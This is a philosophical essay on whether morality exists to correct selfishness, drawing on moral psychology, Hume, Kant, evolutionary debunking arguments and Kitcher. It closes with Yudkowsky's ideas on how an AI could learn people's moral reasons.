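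The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory makes room for such rules. It proposes that people everywhere have moral intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, but that cultures differ in how much weight they give each. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* describes purity as a concern with sanctity and avoiding contamination. The exact list is uncertain. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five-part pattern did not hold up in a study of 27 countries, and that a revised questionnaire, used in 19 countries, splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Researchers disagree about purity in particular. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the cooperation theory for neglecting disgust.

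Curry and colleagues reply that people moralise disgust only when it helps them to cooperate. Someone who leaves a corpse unburied may spread disease, whereas someone who eats rotten food harms only himself. They also suggest cooperative explanations for sexual rules, such as that adultery breaks an agreement and that an affair with a married person resembles theft. Cows may be sacred because Hindus regard the cow as a mother, in which case the rule is about family.

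Some of these explanations are good, but others seem strained, such as the idea that masturbation is shameful because it suggests that a man can't attract a mate. Even if they were all correct, they would not help the corrective account much. A rule against masturbation, for example, does not stop anyone from gaining at another person's expense. Cooperation is a broader idea than restraint. Curry and colleagues count adopting local conventions as cooperation, and people often follow a convention without giving anything up.

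The philosopher David Wong made a different criticism, that morality also offers ideals of a worthwhile life. Confucians admire someone who greets a guest or mourns a parent gracefully, both because the ritual expresses respect and because it is beautiful. Curry and colleagues answered that people have many goals, and that on their theory only the cooperative ones are moral. That keeps the theory simple, but it implies that the beauty of a funeral has nothing to do with morality, and the Confucian philosopher Xunzi would have disagreed.

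Purity rules are stronger evidence against the claim that moral rules are all about selfishness than against the claim that morality functions to restrain it. *Hand over Heart Primes Moral Judgments and Behavior* quotes a definition by Haidt and Selin Kesebir, in which the parts of a moral system work together to "suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". Haidt can consistently accept this definition and still insist that moral codes are about much more than selfishness, because shared rules about food may lead people to trust one another.

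### Wrongs people commit for others

Much wrongdoing is not selfish either. Suppose a raid on the next village would leave a man 1 worse off, the rest of his own village 4 better off and the other village 10 worse off. He gives his fellow villagers' interests 0.5 of the weight he gives his own, and outsiders' interests 0.05. He therefore counts his village's gain as 2 and the outsiders' loss as 0.5. After subtracting his own loss of 1, he is still 0.5 ahead, so he joins the raid, even though it leaves everyone together 7 worse off. If he were more selfish and gave his fellow villagers' interests a weight of only 0.2, he would stay at home, and the raid would be prevented.

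The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles showed in 2007 how such people could have evolved. In their simulations, altruists made sacrifices to benefit their own group, and people hostile to outsiders lost the gains from peaceful exchange, so each trait put its bearer at a disadvantage. But groups with many members who had both traits tended to win wars and replace the groups they defeated. Neither altruism nor hostility could have spread alone under the conditions Choi and Bowles considered most likely, but the two could spread together. They called the combination parochial altruism. The result depends on how often early humans fought and how many died, and archaeologists disagree about both. Still, the model shows that people can be capable of self-sacrifice without being any kinder to strangers.

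The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai went further in *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They argued that most people who commit violence feel that it is right, or even required, to create, protect or repair a relationship. For example, a father might beat a disobedient son, a gang member might avenge a friend, or a family might kill a daughter who has eloped. On this view, the attacker's moral feelings drive him to violence, sometimes against his fear or pity.

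Some societies make violence a moral duty, although violent men also have a selfish motive to describe their violence that way, and self-serving beliefs about one's own side are common. Curry and colleagues cite earlier research on 168 societies, in which vengeance by the victim's relatives was legitimate in 90 and a moral imperative in 38. An ethnographer quoted by Alfano and colleagues wrote that among the Pashtun, an unavenged murder was a stain on the honour of the dead man's family. A Pashtun who would rather stay at home and live a long life is therefore under moral pressure to be less selfish, which may lead to another death.

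A defender can answer that vengeance protects people where there are no police, since a family that never retaliates is an easy target. This grudger's strategy probably explains a good deal, but not why people keep a feud going when it is destroying both families. Among Montenegrin tribes, people outside a feud badly wanted it to end, but they respected a clan that refused to give up before the score was even. Curry and colleagues also count taking revenge for an injury as reciprocity and avenging a relative as helping family, so approval of a blood feud appears in their table as approval of cooperation.

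### A bias towards one's own side

Defenders of the corrective account can allow for faults other than selfishness by saying that morality corrects partiality in general, whether towards oneself, one's relatives or one's nation. Hume's generous father, who would steal grain for his daughter, shows that limited sympathy can do the same damage as selfishness. The raider is similarly partial, but to a larger group.

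This version explains why raiding is wrong, but it fits many actual moral codes badly because they demand partiality. Some of these demands can pass an impartial assessment, as Brad Hooker's distinction between levels of impartiality allows. For example, most children do well if every parent looks after his own. But a duty to join the raid cannot pass in the same way, because the other village loses more than the raiders gain. Here the moral rule causes the damage, and something else has to correct it. A defender may answer that such a rule isn't really a moral one, but that changes the question from what moral codes contain to which rules deserve obedience.

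The wider notion of bias could also make the account impossible to refute. Charity would correct selfishness, loyalty would correct indifference to the group, and hospitality to strangers would correct loyalty. Whatever a rule required, one could find an opposite bias for it to correct. To avoid this, a defender needs to decide in advance whose interests count. If outsiders' interests count, then truces and hospitality support the account, while duties of revenge and conquest are evidence against it. If only the group's own members count, then a duty to fight for the group fits easily, but the account covers only the restraint of selfishness within groups and gives no grounds for objecting to war. This narrower claim agrees better with the survey, in which people praised helping the group in nearly three quarters of the societies. It also agrees with most evolutionary theories of cooperation,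 which are about partners and neighbours rather than humanity as a whole.

### If nobody were selfish

Another test of the corrective account is to imagine people without the fault morality is said to correct, and see how much of morality they would still need. In his *Enquiry*, Hume imagined everyone caring as much about others' interests as their own. He thought they would have no use for property or promises. Neighbours would have no reason to mark the boundary between their fields if neither cared who got the harvest, and nobody would need to bind someone by a promise to do what he already wanted. Hume thought that loving families come close to this condition, and that religious enthusiasts who tried to hold all goods in common had failed because their selfishness returned.

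Unselfish people can still harm each other. Suppose two people each care only about the other, and each can give help that leaves the helper 3 worse off and the other person only 1 better off. Both will help, and each will end up 2 worse off than if neither had.

| | The other person helps | The other person does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **She helps** | She gets −2, the other gets −2 | She gets −3, the other gets 1 |
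| **She does not help** | She gets 1, the other gets −3 | She gets 0, the other gets 0 |

Whatever the other person does, helping leaves him 1 better off, and she does not care how it affects her, so she helps. He reasons in the same way, and both end at −2, although each would rather see the other at 0. They have the same kind of problem as two selfish people who refuse to help each other, and they need the same remedy, a rule, even though they are selfless. If they could promise each other not to help, and trust each other to keep the promise, each would get more of what he or she wants.

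Hume similarly wrote that if a favour would hurt my friend more than it helped me, I would be the first to oppose his "imprudent generosity". But the people Hume imagined count their own interests as well as those of others. A person with a concern weight of 1 values the help at 1 and her own loss at 3, so she does nothing. The two altruists go wrong because they give their own interests no weight. An impartial judge would tell them to give those interests more weight, so impartiality corrects them too, even though they aren't selfish.

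People who cared equally about everyone would still need rules to coordinate their actions. Two lifeguards might care equally about everyone on a beach, yet both run to the same swimmer when two get into trouble at opposite ends. A rule about who covers which end would have saved the other swimmer. Both lifeguards want the same result, so neither needs persuading to follow such a rule, but they do need to know what the rule is.

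Gregory Kavka argued in 1995 that even morally perfect people would need government. He was replying to James Madison, who wrote in 1788 that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Kavka argued that people of perfect goodwill would still have limited knowledge and would disagree about what is right. Suppose half of a town thinks it would be wrong to flood the old cemetery for a dam, and the other half thinks it would be wrong to leave the houses downstream unprotected. Neither side wants personal gain, so nobody can be bought off, and people who think they are defending the dead or the living may be less willing to compromise than people who only want money. The town needs a way to reach a decision that both sides will accept.

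A defender can fairly say that Kavka's argument is about government, and that a timetable or a voting procedure isn't a moral code. But the losing side in the town has to accept a decision it believes is wrong, and telling its members that refusing would be selfish doesn't explain why they should accept it. If they have a duty to go along with the vote, it is a moral duty that does not correct self-interest.

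Kant went further than Kavka and imagined a "holy will" that could not go wrong. He wrote that "ought" is out of place for such a being, because it already wants what the moral law requires. Human beings experience the law as a command because they also want other things. Kant thought that the moral law holds for a holy will too, which separates his view from a strong version of the corrective account. Honesty would be right even for a being that had never felt tempted to lie. On his view, our imperfections explain why we experience morality as a command, but what it requires does not depend on them. The temptations do not have to be selfish. A kind nurse may want to spare a patient a painful treatment that he needs, and she experiences her duty as a command just as a greedy man does.

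### Living well

Aristotle thought that a person who has to keep overcoming his desires has not yet reached virtue. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguished the self-controlled man, who wants to take too much and stops himself, from the temperate man, who doesn't want it. Likewise, a generous person gives gladly, while someone who finds giving painful would prefer to keep the money. Aristotle saw the virtues as part of living well, along with friendship and the use of reason. He also said that a good man should love himself, as long as he seeks what is fine rather than the largest share of money and honours.

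Philippa Foot's reply, that virtues are corrective for human beings in general, applies here too. She can agree with Aristotle about the best people and still think that virtues exist because of everyone else. A more serious objection to Aristotle is that a man could live well by his standards while other people did his work. Aristotle, who defended slavery, could explain what makes a Greek gentleman's life go well without looking at that life from the slave's point of view. Smith and Kant tried to correct this kind of omission.

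Bishop Butler doubted that people love themselves too much. By self-love he meant a concern for one's own happiness over a whole life, which he distinguished from particular desires for food, revenge or a friend's company. As Adams (1998) reconstructs his argument in *Self-Love and the Vices of Self-Preference*, happiness consists in satisfying particular desires, so a man who wanted only his own happiness would have nothing to be happy about. Satisfying a desire for someone else's happiness can contribute to one's own as much as satisfying any other desire. In one story, when Butler learned from his steward that he had 500 pounds, he said it was a shame for a bishop to have so much money and gave all of it to a man collecting for charity. Presumably he enjoyed giving it away.

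Butler thought that people have too little regard even for their own good, because their passions carry them away. Adams builds on this to argue that selfishness need not involve self-love. A small child can refuse to share a teddy bear long before she has any idea of her life as a whole. A man may take more than his share of the food even though he knows it is bad for him. If this is right, teaching people to care less about their own happiness would be a poor way to make them less selfish, and giving them other things to care about might work better.

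Adams admits that self-love and kindness do not automatically agree. Someone with different interests might not have enjoyed giving away the 500 pounds, and people whom society has shut out may find little happiness in serving it. Butler did not entirely reject the corrective account either. He wrote elsewhere that vice is mostly caring unreasonably much about ourselves compared with other people. His two remarks are consistent if people neglect their own long-term good but neglect other people even more.

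Some philosophers defend a degree of self-preference as right in itself. Cottingham (1991), in *The Ethics of Self-Concern*, objects to the familiar lesson that a child must learn he is "nothing special". He argues that hardly anyone who teaches this lives by it, and that anyone who did would have little time for an education, a career or close friends. He cites Aristotle's point that a person can have only a few real friends, because friendship takes time. He also defends Richard Price's eighteenth-century view that if something would do equal good to me and to a stranger, I may keep it. On this view, a concern weight slightly below 1 needs no correcting. Cottingham agrees that self-preference has limits, and that I should, for example, give up my free afternoon if my neighbour's house is on fire.

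In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf imagined someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person spends his time feeding the hungry or raising money, so he does not read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Wolf thought he would be missing a good deal, and she would not want her friends to be like him. Her question was which interests it is good for a person to have; as Finlay (2007) notes in *Too Much Morality*, she was not complaining that sainthood is bad for the saint. An oboist who practises six hours a day may be neither serving other people nor seeking her own advantage, so the choice between selfishness and morality leaves out what she mainly cares about.

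Bernard Williams thought that commitments like these give people their reasons for living. The eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin had argued that if a fire threatens an archbishop and a servant, one should save the more valuable man, even if the servant is a relative, and asked what magic there was in the word "my". In 1976, Williams considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. Williams thought that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits a man to save his wife then, he has had "one thought too many", since his wife might well have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

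Defenders of the view that morality corrects for self-interest can accept much of this. A correction for self-interest does not have to abolish it, and a rule that lets husbands save their wives may be fair to everyone. Williams objected to having to consult the rule at all. That is a good objection to a morality that people must consult before every action, but a weaker one if they consult it only when something has gone wrong. For example, most people would look for an impartial rule if the husband were a fire officer who sent every engine to his own street.

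### Too little regard for oneself

In "Selflessness and the Loss of Self" (1993), Jean Hampton described the opposite fault to selfishness. She argued that people often admire self-sacrifice when they should be worried by it. A woman may look after her husband and children so completely that she no longer has any plans or wishes of her own. Hampton thought such a woman fails to give herself the respect she gives everyone else, although she is worth as much as they are. She may also teach her children that it is all right to use people. Hampton did not object to all sacrifice, since a person can freely choose to give up a great deal for someone she loves. But a woman with no plans or wishes of her own behaves like one of the two altruists, except that nobody makes sacrifices for her in return.

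Finlay denies that this fault is a moral one. He thinks morality, as people ordinarily use the word, concerns only the interests of others. If someone in a burning building holds back so that others can reach the exit, an observer may call him foolish but would not call him immoral. People condemn those who take too much for themselves, but they condemn those who take too little only if someone else suffers for it. Many philosophers have added duties to oneself because morality seems too demanding without them. Finlay prefers to accept a demanding morality and deny that people always have most reason to do what it requires. He regards morality as one consideration among several, and thinks most people care more about their other goals than about either morality or self-interest.

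This would help the corrective account, because sexual purity, the oboe and the exhausted mother would no longer be counterexamples. But Finlay says he is describing what the word means in his own moral community, and he admits people who identify morality with God's commands use it differently. Many of the societies in the surveys probably use it differently too. His definition therefore defends the account as a description of one part of what people call morality, as Mackie's narrow sense did. A morality that counted only other people's interests would also require each of the two altruists to help, leaving both at −2.

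His observation about blame is more useful to a defender than his definition. If morality aimed at an exact balance between oneself and others, people should object to giving too much as well as to taking too much. They mostly object to taking too much, which makes sense if they have usually had to deal with neighbours who did that. Praising sacrifice does little harm among such neighbours. But the woman Hampton described hears the same praise, and her family may have no reason to tell her that it was meant for people who take too much.

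## If morality began as a correction, should we trust it more or less?

The woman Hampton described might one day learn that people began to praise sacrifice because it restrained neighbours who took too much. She could not tell from this history alone whether to go on believing the praise. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, the views might be correct, and a reader would have to examine Marx's reasons to find out. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Accepting a claim merely because of its origin is just as much a mistake, so starting as a remedy for something bad is not enough to make morality trustworthy.

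Origins do sometimes matter. If a man decides what to believe by tossing a coin, he has no good reason to keep the belief once he remembers how he got it. A debunking argument claims that a belief loses support because of how it was caused. It needs one premise about what caused the belief and another saying that this cause had no connection with whether the belief is true. Kahane adds that the cause must also rule out better reasons for the belief. Marx's illness, for example, might have drawn his attention to alienation, and he might then have found good evidence about it.

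Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns she has taken the pill should stop relying on the belief until she has checked a history book, even though the belief is true.

If morality began as a correction, how much more we should trust it for that reason depends on what it corrected. If it corrected beliefs biased in the believer's own favour, its origin is a reason to trust it more. Similarly, a bargainer who reads a lawsuit before learning which side she is on avoids a known source of error, so her guess about the judge's ruling deserves more trust. But if morality corrected goals centred on oneself, it only had to change what people did, and false beliefs can do that. A belief that dead ancestors punish thieves could stop people from stealing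 even if no ancestors were watching. Hume and Smith compared moral correction to correcting one's eyesight, but a distant tree has a real size that the corrected judgement can match, and morality may have nothing like that.

### Street's dilemma

Realists about value think it does. They hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that they cannot give a satisfactory account of how evolution relates to such truths:

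1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. It did so indirectly, by favouring animals that felt drawn to feed their young or return a favour, long before anyone could judge that they ought to.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, or that it led people towards them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, our ancestors were like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. They could have arrived only by luck, so most of our value judgements are probably wrong.
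4. If it led people towards such truths, this must be because ancestors who grasped them left more descendants.
5. But there is a better explanation. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the thought was true.
6. Realism therefore leads either to an implausible scepticism or to bad science, and we should give it up.

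Street supports the fifth step by asking what use such truths would have been. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn, but it is hard to see how anyone would be hurt by missing an independent truth about parental duty. Her explanation also covers judgements that many people now reject, such as that outsiders matter less. A realist can hardly say that people evolved to believe this because it is true. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the view that evolution tracked moral facts and argues that the main objections to it fail, but most realists have responded to Street in other ways.

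Many of them say that people can correct their values by reasoning. Street answers that people can assess their values only by means of other values, which selection has also influenced. If she is right, Smith's impartial spectator doesn't provide an independent check either, since he only sets some evolved feelings against others. But her answer is convincing only if selection has influenced nearly all our values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some people think we should all stop having children, a belief that natural selection can hardly have encouraged. Kahane thinks this sort of variety supports lowering our confidence in each moral belief according to how much evolution influenced it, rather than giving up all moral beliefs.

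Street thinks that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, so there was no independent truth for evolution to lead us away from, and she does not conclude that nothing matters. On her view, Ana can learn that her sense of fairness evolved to keep the peace and still have good reason to be fair, as long as she still values fairness after reflecting on everything else she cares about.

### Joyce's argument

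Joyce does not think morality can be rescued so easily, because he takes moral judgements to claim an authority that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. His argument, as Kahane presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. People make moral judgements because their ancestors evolved a moral sense.
2. The explanation of how this happened "nowhere presupposes that the beliefs in question are true". To explain why people who condemned theft did well, nobody needs to assume that theft really was wrong.
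3. Moral judgements therefore come from a process that is independent of their truth.
4. Unless we find some other support for them, we have no grounds for believing them or for denying them.

Joyce suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction. This assumes they still have good reasons to want what is useful, but Kahane points out that concern for one's own welfare also has an evolutionary explanation.

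*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that explaining a moral belief only by evolution and culture is incomplete if people sometimes hold the belief because they have recognised a good reason for it. Such an explanation would be like an account of a competent mathematician's beliefs that never mentioned mathematics. This is a fair objection to the claim that biology alone refutes morality, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that there are moral reasons to recognise.

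### Can impartiality escape?

de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, accept that evolution discredits some moral beliefs but think that one important belief escapes. This is Sidgwick's principle of equal concern for everyone's good, which they call universal benevolence. Selection can explain why people favour themselves and their children. However, anyone who followed Sidgwick's principle would have given food to strangers' children and left fewer descendants.

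According to Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer regard the belief in benevolence as a by-product of reason. In their view, people evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and it then let them see truths that didn't help them survive. They conclude that this settles Sidgwick's conflict between egoism and benevolence, since it undermines the support for egoism but not for benevolence.

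But selection does not favour egoism. A mother who leaves many descendants will favour her children over strangers. A strict egoist cares about neither for their own sake, while universal benevolence requires equal concern for both. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reassesses the 2012 paper of the same title, Crisp (2025) argues that selection would produce neither egoism nor universal benevolence. In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) concludes that the evolutionary debunking argument discredits both principles or neither.

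Crisp used to think egoism was about as reasonable as benevolence, but he now has more doubts about it. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants will give up their own good for others without caring who benefits. The first group seems less rational to him. He also thinks egoism depends more than benevolence does on there being a self that lasts through time. If there are only successive moments of experience, it is hard to say whose good an egoist is pursuing. These reasons to doubt egoism have little to do with Darwin. Crisp does not claim to have settled the matter, since he thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally competent people disagree with them.

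Another of Kahane's objections bears directly on the corrective account. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Somebody tells him that his backyard is nothing special, so if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, he should stop. In the same way, if selection gave people a concern for their own children that has nothing to do with the truth, extending that concern to all children does not help. An egoist could even say that only an accident of evolution makes her care about anyone else.

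Singer compares moral reasoning to mathematics, but this difficulty remains. Mathematics grew out of counting, and an animal that miscounted nearby lions was likely to be harmed. If concern for children never tracked any truth, extending it is less like doing mathematics and more like a pointless exercise.

### Is pain bad?

Universal benevolence also leaves open what a person's good consists of. Singer would certainly include freedom from pain. But Street points out that a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants, so selection explains why people think pain is bad at least as well as it explains why they favour their children.

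Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that this leaves de Lazari-Radek and Singer with a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, they must stop relying on the belief that pain is bad, since evolution explains that too. They could then promote only things that selection did not lead people to value, such as the ascetic contemplation of deep truths. If they instead say that the badness of pain still seems obvious on reflection, parents can say the same about their duties to their children.

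Some realists answer that if pain is bad, selection has given people a true belief about it, even though selection did not favor the belief for being true. This answer assumes that pain is bad, which is the belief in doubt, although people also have to trust their eyes when they check their eyesight. The answer does not help de Lazari-Radek and Singer, because a parent could likewise start by assuming that she owes more to her own child.

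Bramble tries to defend them by denying that selection explains why people hate pain. He suggests that the earliest creatures to feel pain already hated it because it is bad, and that selection then favoured those that happened to feel it when injured. He admits that pain and the hatred of it might instead have evolved together as an alarm, but doubts this because any feeling could have served as the alarm, whereas pain seems to deserve hatred. However, an effective alarm might also make pain seem to deserve hatred. Street also mentions patients who report that, after certain drugs or operations, they have the same sensation but no longer mind it. This suggests that the sensation can occur without the hatred, although one could reply that these patients no longer feel pain.

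### Progress without moral truth

Philip Kitcher avoids this dispute by denying that morality has to match any independent truth. In *The Ethical Project*, he treats it as a kind of social technology, which improves by doing its job better, as a new pump improves on an old one by moving more water. Moral rules began, on his account, as a remedy for altruism failures, so people make moral progress when they remedy such failures better. He then defines moral truth in terms of progress. A moral statement counts as true if people would adopt it through progressive changes and keep it through all later ones. Joyce's second premise does not undermine this view, because a rule can remedy altruism failures without having tracked an independent truth.

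One of Kitcher's cases is the rejection of slavery. In the 1740s John Woolman, a young Quaker in New Jersey, wrote out a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to. He told his employer and the buyer that he thought slaveholding was inconsistent with Christianity, and later spent years travelling to persuade other Quakers to free the people they held. A realist could say that Woolman had seen a moral truth that his neighbours missed. Kitcher needs only to say that Woolman responded to people whose wishes the slaveholders ignored, and that abolition remedied an enormous altruism failure.

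But the early rules in Kitcher's history kept the peace within a small band, and slaveholders did not regard the people they enslaved as members of their group. A society can settle quarrels among its slaveholders while slavery continues for generations. If morality's function is to correct only failures within the group, it is not clear that Woolman improved anything, and if it covers failures towards anybody, the history does not explain why. Kitcher can reply that functions grow, since people who have made peace within their group begin to trade with outsiders and need rules for dealing with them. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that a slaveholder who profited from the old rules ought to have accepted the new ones.

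A more general objection is that something can have a function that nobody ought to serve. For example, making a thumbscrew more efficient is not a moral improvement. The same applies to evolved behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of male lions, which tend to kill unrelated cubs when they take over a pride. Kitcher answers, roughly, that people could discard thumbscrews but could not live together as human beings without the ethical project. This gives most people a good reason to keep some morality, but it does little to show which morality to keep.

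*Knowledge Versus Understanding* discusses another way to preserve moral progress, proposed by the philosopher Severini. Severini accepts that evolution rules out moral knowledge but thinks moral understanding can still grow. It is unclear how this helps, since someone who understands perfectly how a set of unreliable beliefs fit together may still be wrong about all of them.

### Whom does selflessness benefit?

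Friedrich Nietzsche used the history of morality to attack the praise of selflessness. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he claimed that powerful people first used "good" for themselves and "bad" for those beneath them. The weak could not take revenge openly, so they began to call strength evil and their own meekness good. He compared them to lambs, whose natural dislike of birds of prey is no reason to blame the birds for eating them. Kahane calls this sort of historical explanation sketchy speculation at best, and Nietzsche gave little evidence that the change happened as he described.

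Nietzsche's argument in *The Gay Science* (1882) depends less on ancient history. He wrote that people praise a man's selflessness because they profit from it, even though the praise harms him if he believes it. They likewise praise a hard worker who is ruining his eyesight. If they were selfless themselves, he argued, they would ask such men to stop.

In the helping game, this complaint is fair about some people and not others. Praise that keeps two people helping each other benefits them both. When only one of them ever helps, she loses out every time, and the other gets her help in return for nothing but praise. The woman Hampton described does all the helping. Nietzsche gives her a better reason for suspicion than Joyce does, because she can check who benefits without knowing anything about human evolution.

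Nietzsche did not think that a shameful origin was enough to condemn morality. In a part of *The Gay Science* that he added in 1887, he wrote that even if a morality had grown out of an error, its value would still be an open question, though he also wrote that belief in God falls away once people understand how it arose. He judged morality mainly by its effects on people, and he thought it held back the strongest and most creative. Someone who cares more about protecting ordinary people from the strong could accept his history of morality and still welcome the result.

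### How much depends on the history?

Street's and Joyce's arguments do not require morality to have evolved as a correction for self-interest. They would work equally well if it had evolved from affection, as long as the process did not track moral truth. Kahane notes that pure chance would be even worse for morality than selection. Still, how morality evolved matters to some extent. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that the best arguments of this kind rest on substantive claims about how moral judgements evolved, and Street presents her own conclusion as conditional on such claims.

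The corrective history is awkward for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. If people in small groups needed impartial rules to stop them favouring themselves, the usefulness of those rules explains a good deal of impartial thinking too. Reason would be needed, at most, to explain why impartiality extends to complete strangers.

Kitcher's view depends most on the history. If DeScioli and Kurzban are right, moral condemnation arose to help bystanders choose the same side in a fight. Progress in that function would mean choosing sides more quickly and unanimously, so a village that agreed at once on whom to burn as a witch would be morally advanced. Kitcher would surely reject this, and he could say that remedying altruism failures is a better purpose for morality. But he would then need a reason to prefer that purpose, and the history could not supply one.

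## Why might an AI need to model how people correct themselves?

People can live by moral beliefs without knowing what purpose those beliefs first served, but someone who wants to pass them on to a machine has to decide what to copy. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that a list of people's moral conclusions would not be enough, because self-interest has distorted many of them. He thought the machine should also learn how people reach their conclusions and how they recognise that some of them are wrong. He was writing about a hypothetical AI that could rewrite its own program, and he called it Friendly if it benefited people and did not harm them.

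### A mind without a centre

The argument begins with evolution, which favoured animals that looked after themselves, their young and their allies. Human goals are therefore observer-centred, meaning that they refer back to the person who holds them, and this is usually true even of kindness. Yudkowsky thought that a designed mind need not have goals of this form. He imagined pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what was behind it. Such an AI might maintain itself in order to help people, much as a writer looks after her computer, but its own welfare would not be one of its aims.

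An AI without self-interest would differ from a saint, who can still be tempted because she has interests of her own that she has learned to set aside. In Yudkowsky's view, evolution added self-centred goals to minds that could have worked without them, so a designer can leave them out. He thought it would be hopeless to build a selfish AI and then try to suppress its selfishness, particularly if it could rewrite itself.

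He applied the same reasoning to beliefs. People who sincerely overrate themselves win followers more easily, as in his example of the four would-be chiefs, but a designed mind has no history of competing for followers. He wrote that it would be as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself. He then qualified this, because a malfunction is more likely to involve something inside the machine, such as a signal that records success, than a tadpole.

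### Why Sally won't look out for John

If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", she will take him to mean that everyone should look out for themselves. To get her help, he has to appeal to her own goals or give a reason that would also matter to other people. Yudkowsky used the term "semantics of objectivity" for the second approach, which presents a moral claim as true or false without relying on anything listeners would consider specific to one person. For example, someone using this approach might say "Hours are what count" instead of "I want the larger share". People can argue this way even if there are no moral facts, as long as their listeners have enough in common.

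Yudkowsky also described a pressure he called moral symmetry: people expect special treatment to be justified by something special about the person who receives it. In his example, a woman proposes that an AI should give half weight to the wishes of anyone whose surname begins with P. When her listeners ask why, she says that she would be unhappy living among such people as equals. When that doesn't persuade them, she claims that these people are responsible for 90% of all mime performances. The reason is silly, but she has started to look for a relevant difference, and her listeners can check whether the claim is true.

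Yudkowsky traced moral symmetry partly to how people think about causes and partly to a long history of persuading others and resisting persuasion. Anyone who would hand over all his money after hearing there was no reason to would soon have none left. This pressure helps produce the principle of moral equality, but Yudkowsky distinguished between the two.

This gives the corrective account only limited support. Yudkowsky wrote that many personal philosophies focus on the struggle between selfishness and altruism, but he did not call moral philosophy as a whole a compensation for selfishness. In his account, noble principles could evolve partly because they did little to restrain anyone. A chief could sincerely believe in serving the tribe and still persuade himself that this required him to keep the best meat. Principles gained influence later, as people wrote down and passed on advice on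 recognising rationalisation. Moral reasoning would then have evolved for some other reason, and people would have later found that they could use it to correct selfishness.

Yudkowsky thought evolution was free to give people principles that would make them altruists nearly all the time if they stopped rationalising. This seems too hopeful, because some people's principles include duties of revenge, and a man who stopped making excuses for neglecting those duties would become more dangerous.

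### Ana teaches a machine

Yudkowsky used the word "shaper" for anything that helps produce a person's moral conclusions, including a principle, a habit of thought or a false belief. Shapers can count for or against one another. Most people would be embarrassed to learn that one of their moral views rested on a false rumour, and this embarrassment is part of what he wanted an AI to learn.

Suppose Ana is teaching an AI system to divide money fairly, and tells it that she should get 700 of the 1,000 euros from the boat. When it asks why, she says people should be paid by the hour, and that she worked 70 hours while Ben worked 30. But Ben's diary shows he also spent 40 hours looking for a buyer, which Ana never asked about.

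| | Ana | The system |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Pay people for their hours | Pay people for their hours |
| Facts | Ana worked 70 hours, Ben 30 | Ana worked 70 hours, Ben 70 |
| Conclusion | 700 euros for Ana | 500 euros for Ana |

The system keeps Ana's principle, corrects her facts and disagrees with her conclusion. If it had learned only from her conclusions, it might have inferred that whoever does the restoring gets 70%, or simply that Ana gets 70%. A hundred more examples would not help if Ana made the same mistake in all of them, and a system that learned from Ben might copy the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky expected two systems that had learned their teachers' reasons to agree more closely than the teachers did. He thought that people who are repeatedly asked "Why?" tend to fall back on reasons that others can share.

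Besides correcting the hours, which is easier, the system would have to answer Ben's question of whether Ana would still favour hours if he had worked them. It would also have to know that she disapproves of choosing principles to suit herself, and it would then be using one of her standards to judge another. Yudkowsky accepted that this is circular, because the system judges each part of a person's outlook by the rest of it. He thought it would work as long as the teacher began with some belief that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad. A teacher who saw nothing wrong with favouring himself would give the system no reason to correct him.

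People also hold sound views they cannot explain. If Ana says that lying to Ben would be wrong but gives a bad argument, the system should not drop the rule just because it has refuted the argument. Yudkowsky wanted it to treat her conviction as evidence of a reason she had not managed to state, and to look for that reason.

### Borrowed faults and borrowed safeguards

This argument is meant partly to stop people from reading human selfishness into a machine. Yudkowsky complained that people expect an AI to resent its low status, rebel and make speeches about it, although humans have such feelings because their ancestors competed for status in tribes. He thought designers who expect a rebellion will add prohibition after prohibition that the AI has no reason of its own to obey. Others want to give an AI self-interest so that it will trade and cooperate as people do. He warned that other instincts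 limit human selfishness, while a machine with only self-interest would be selfish in the way a bacterium is.

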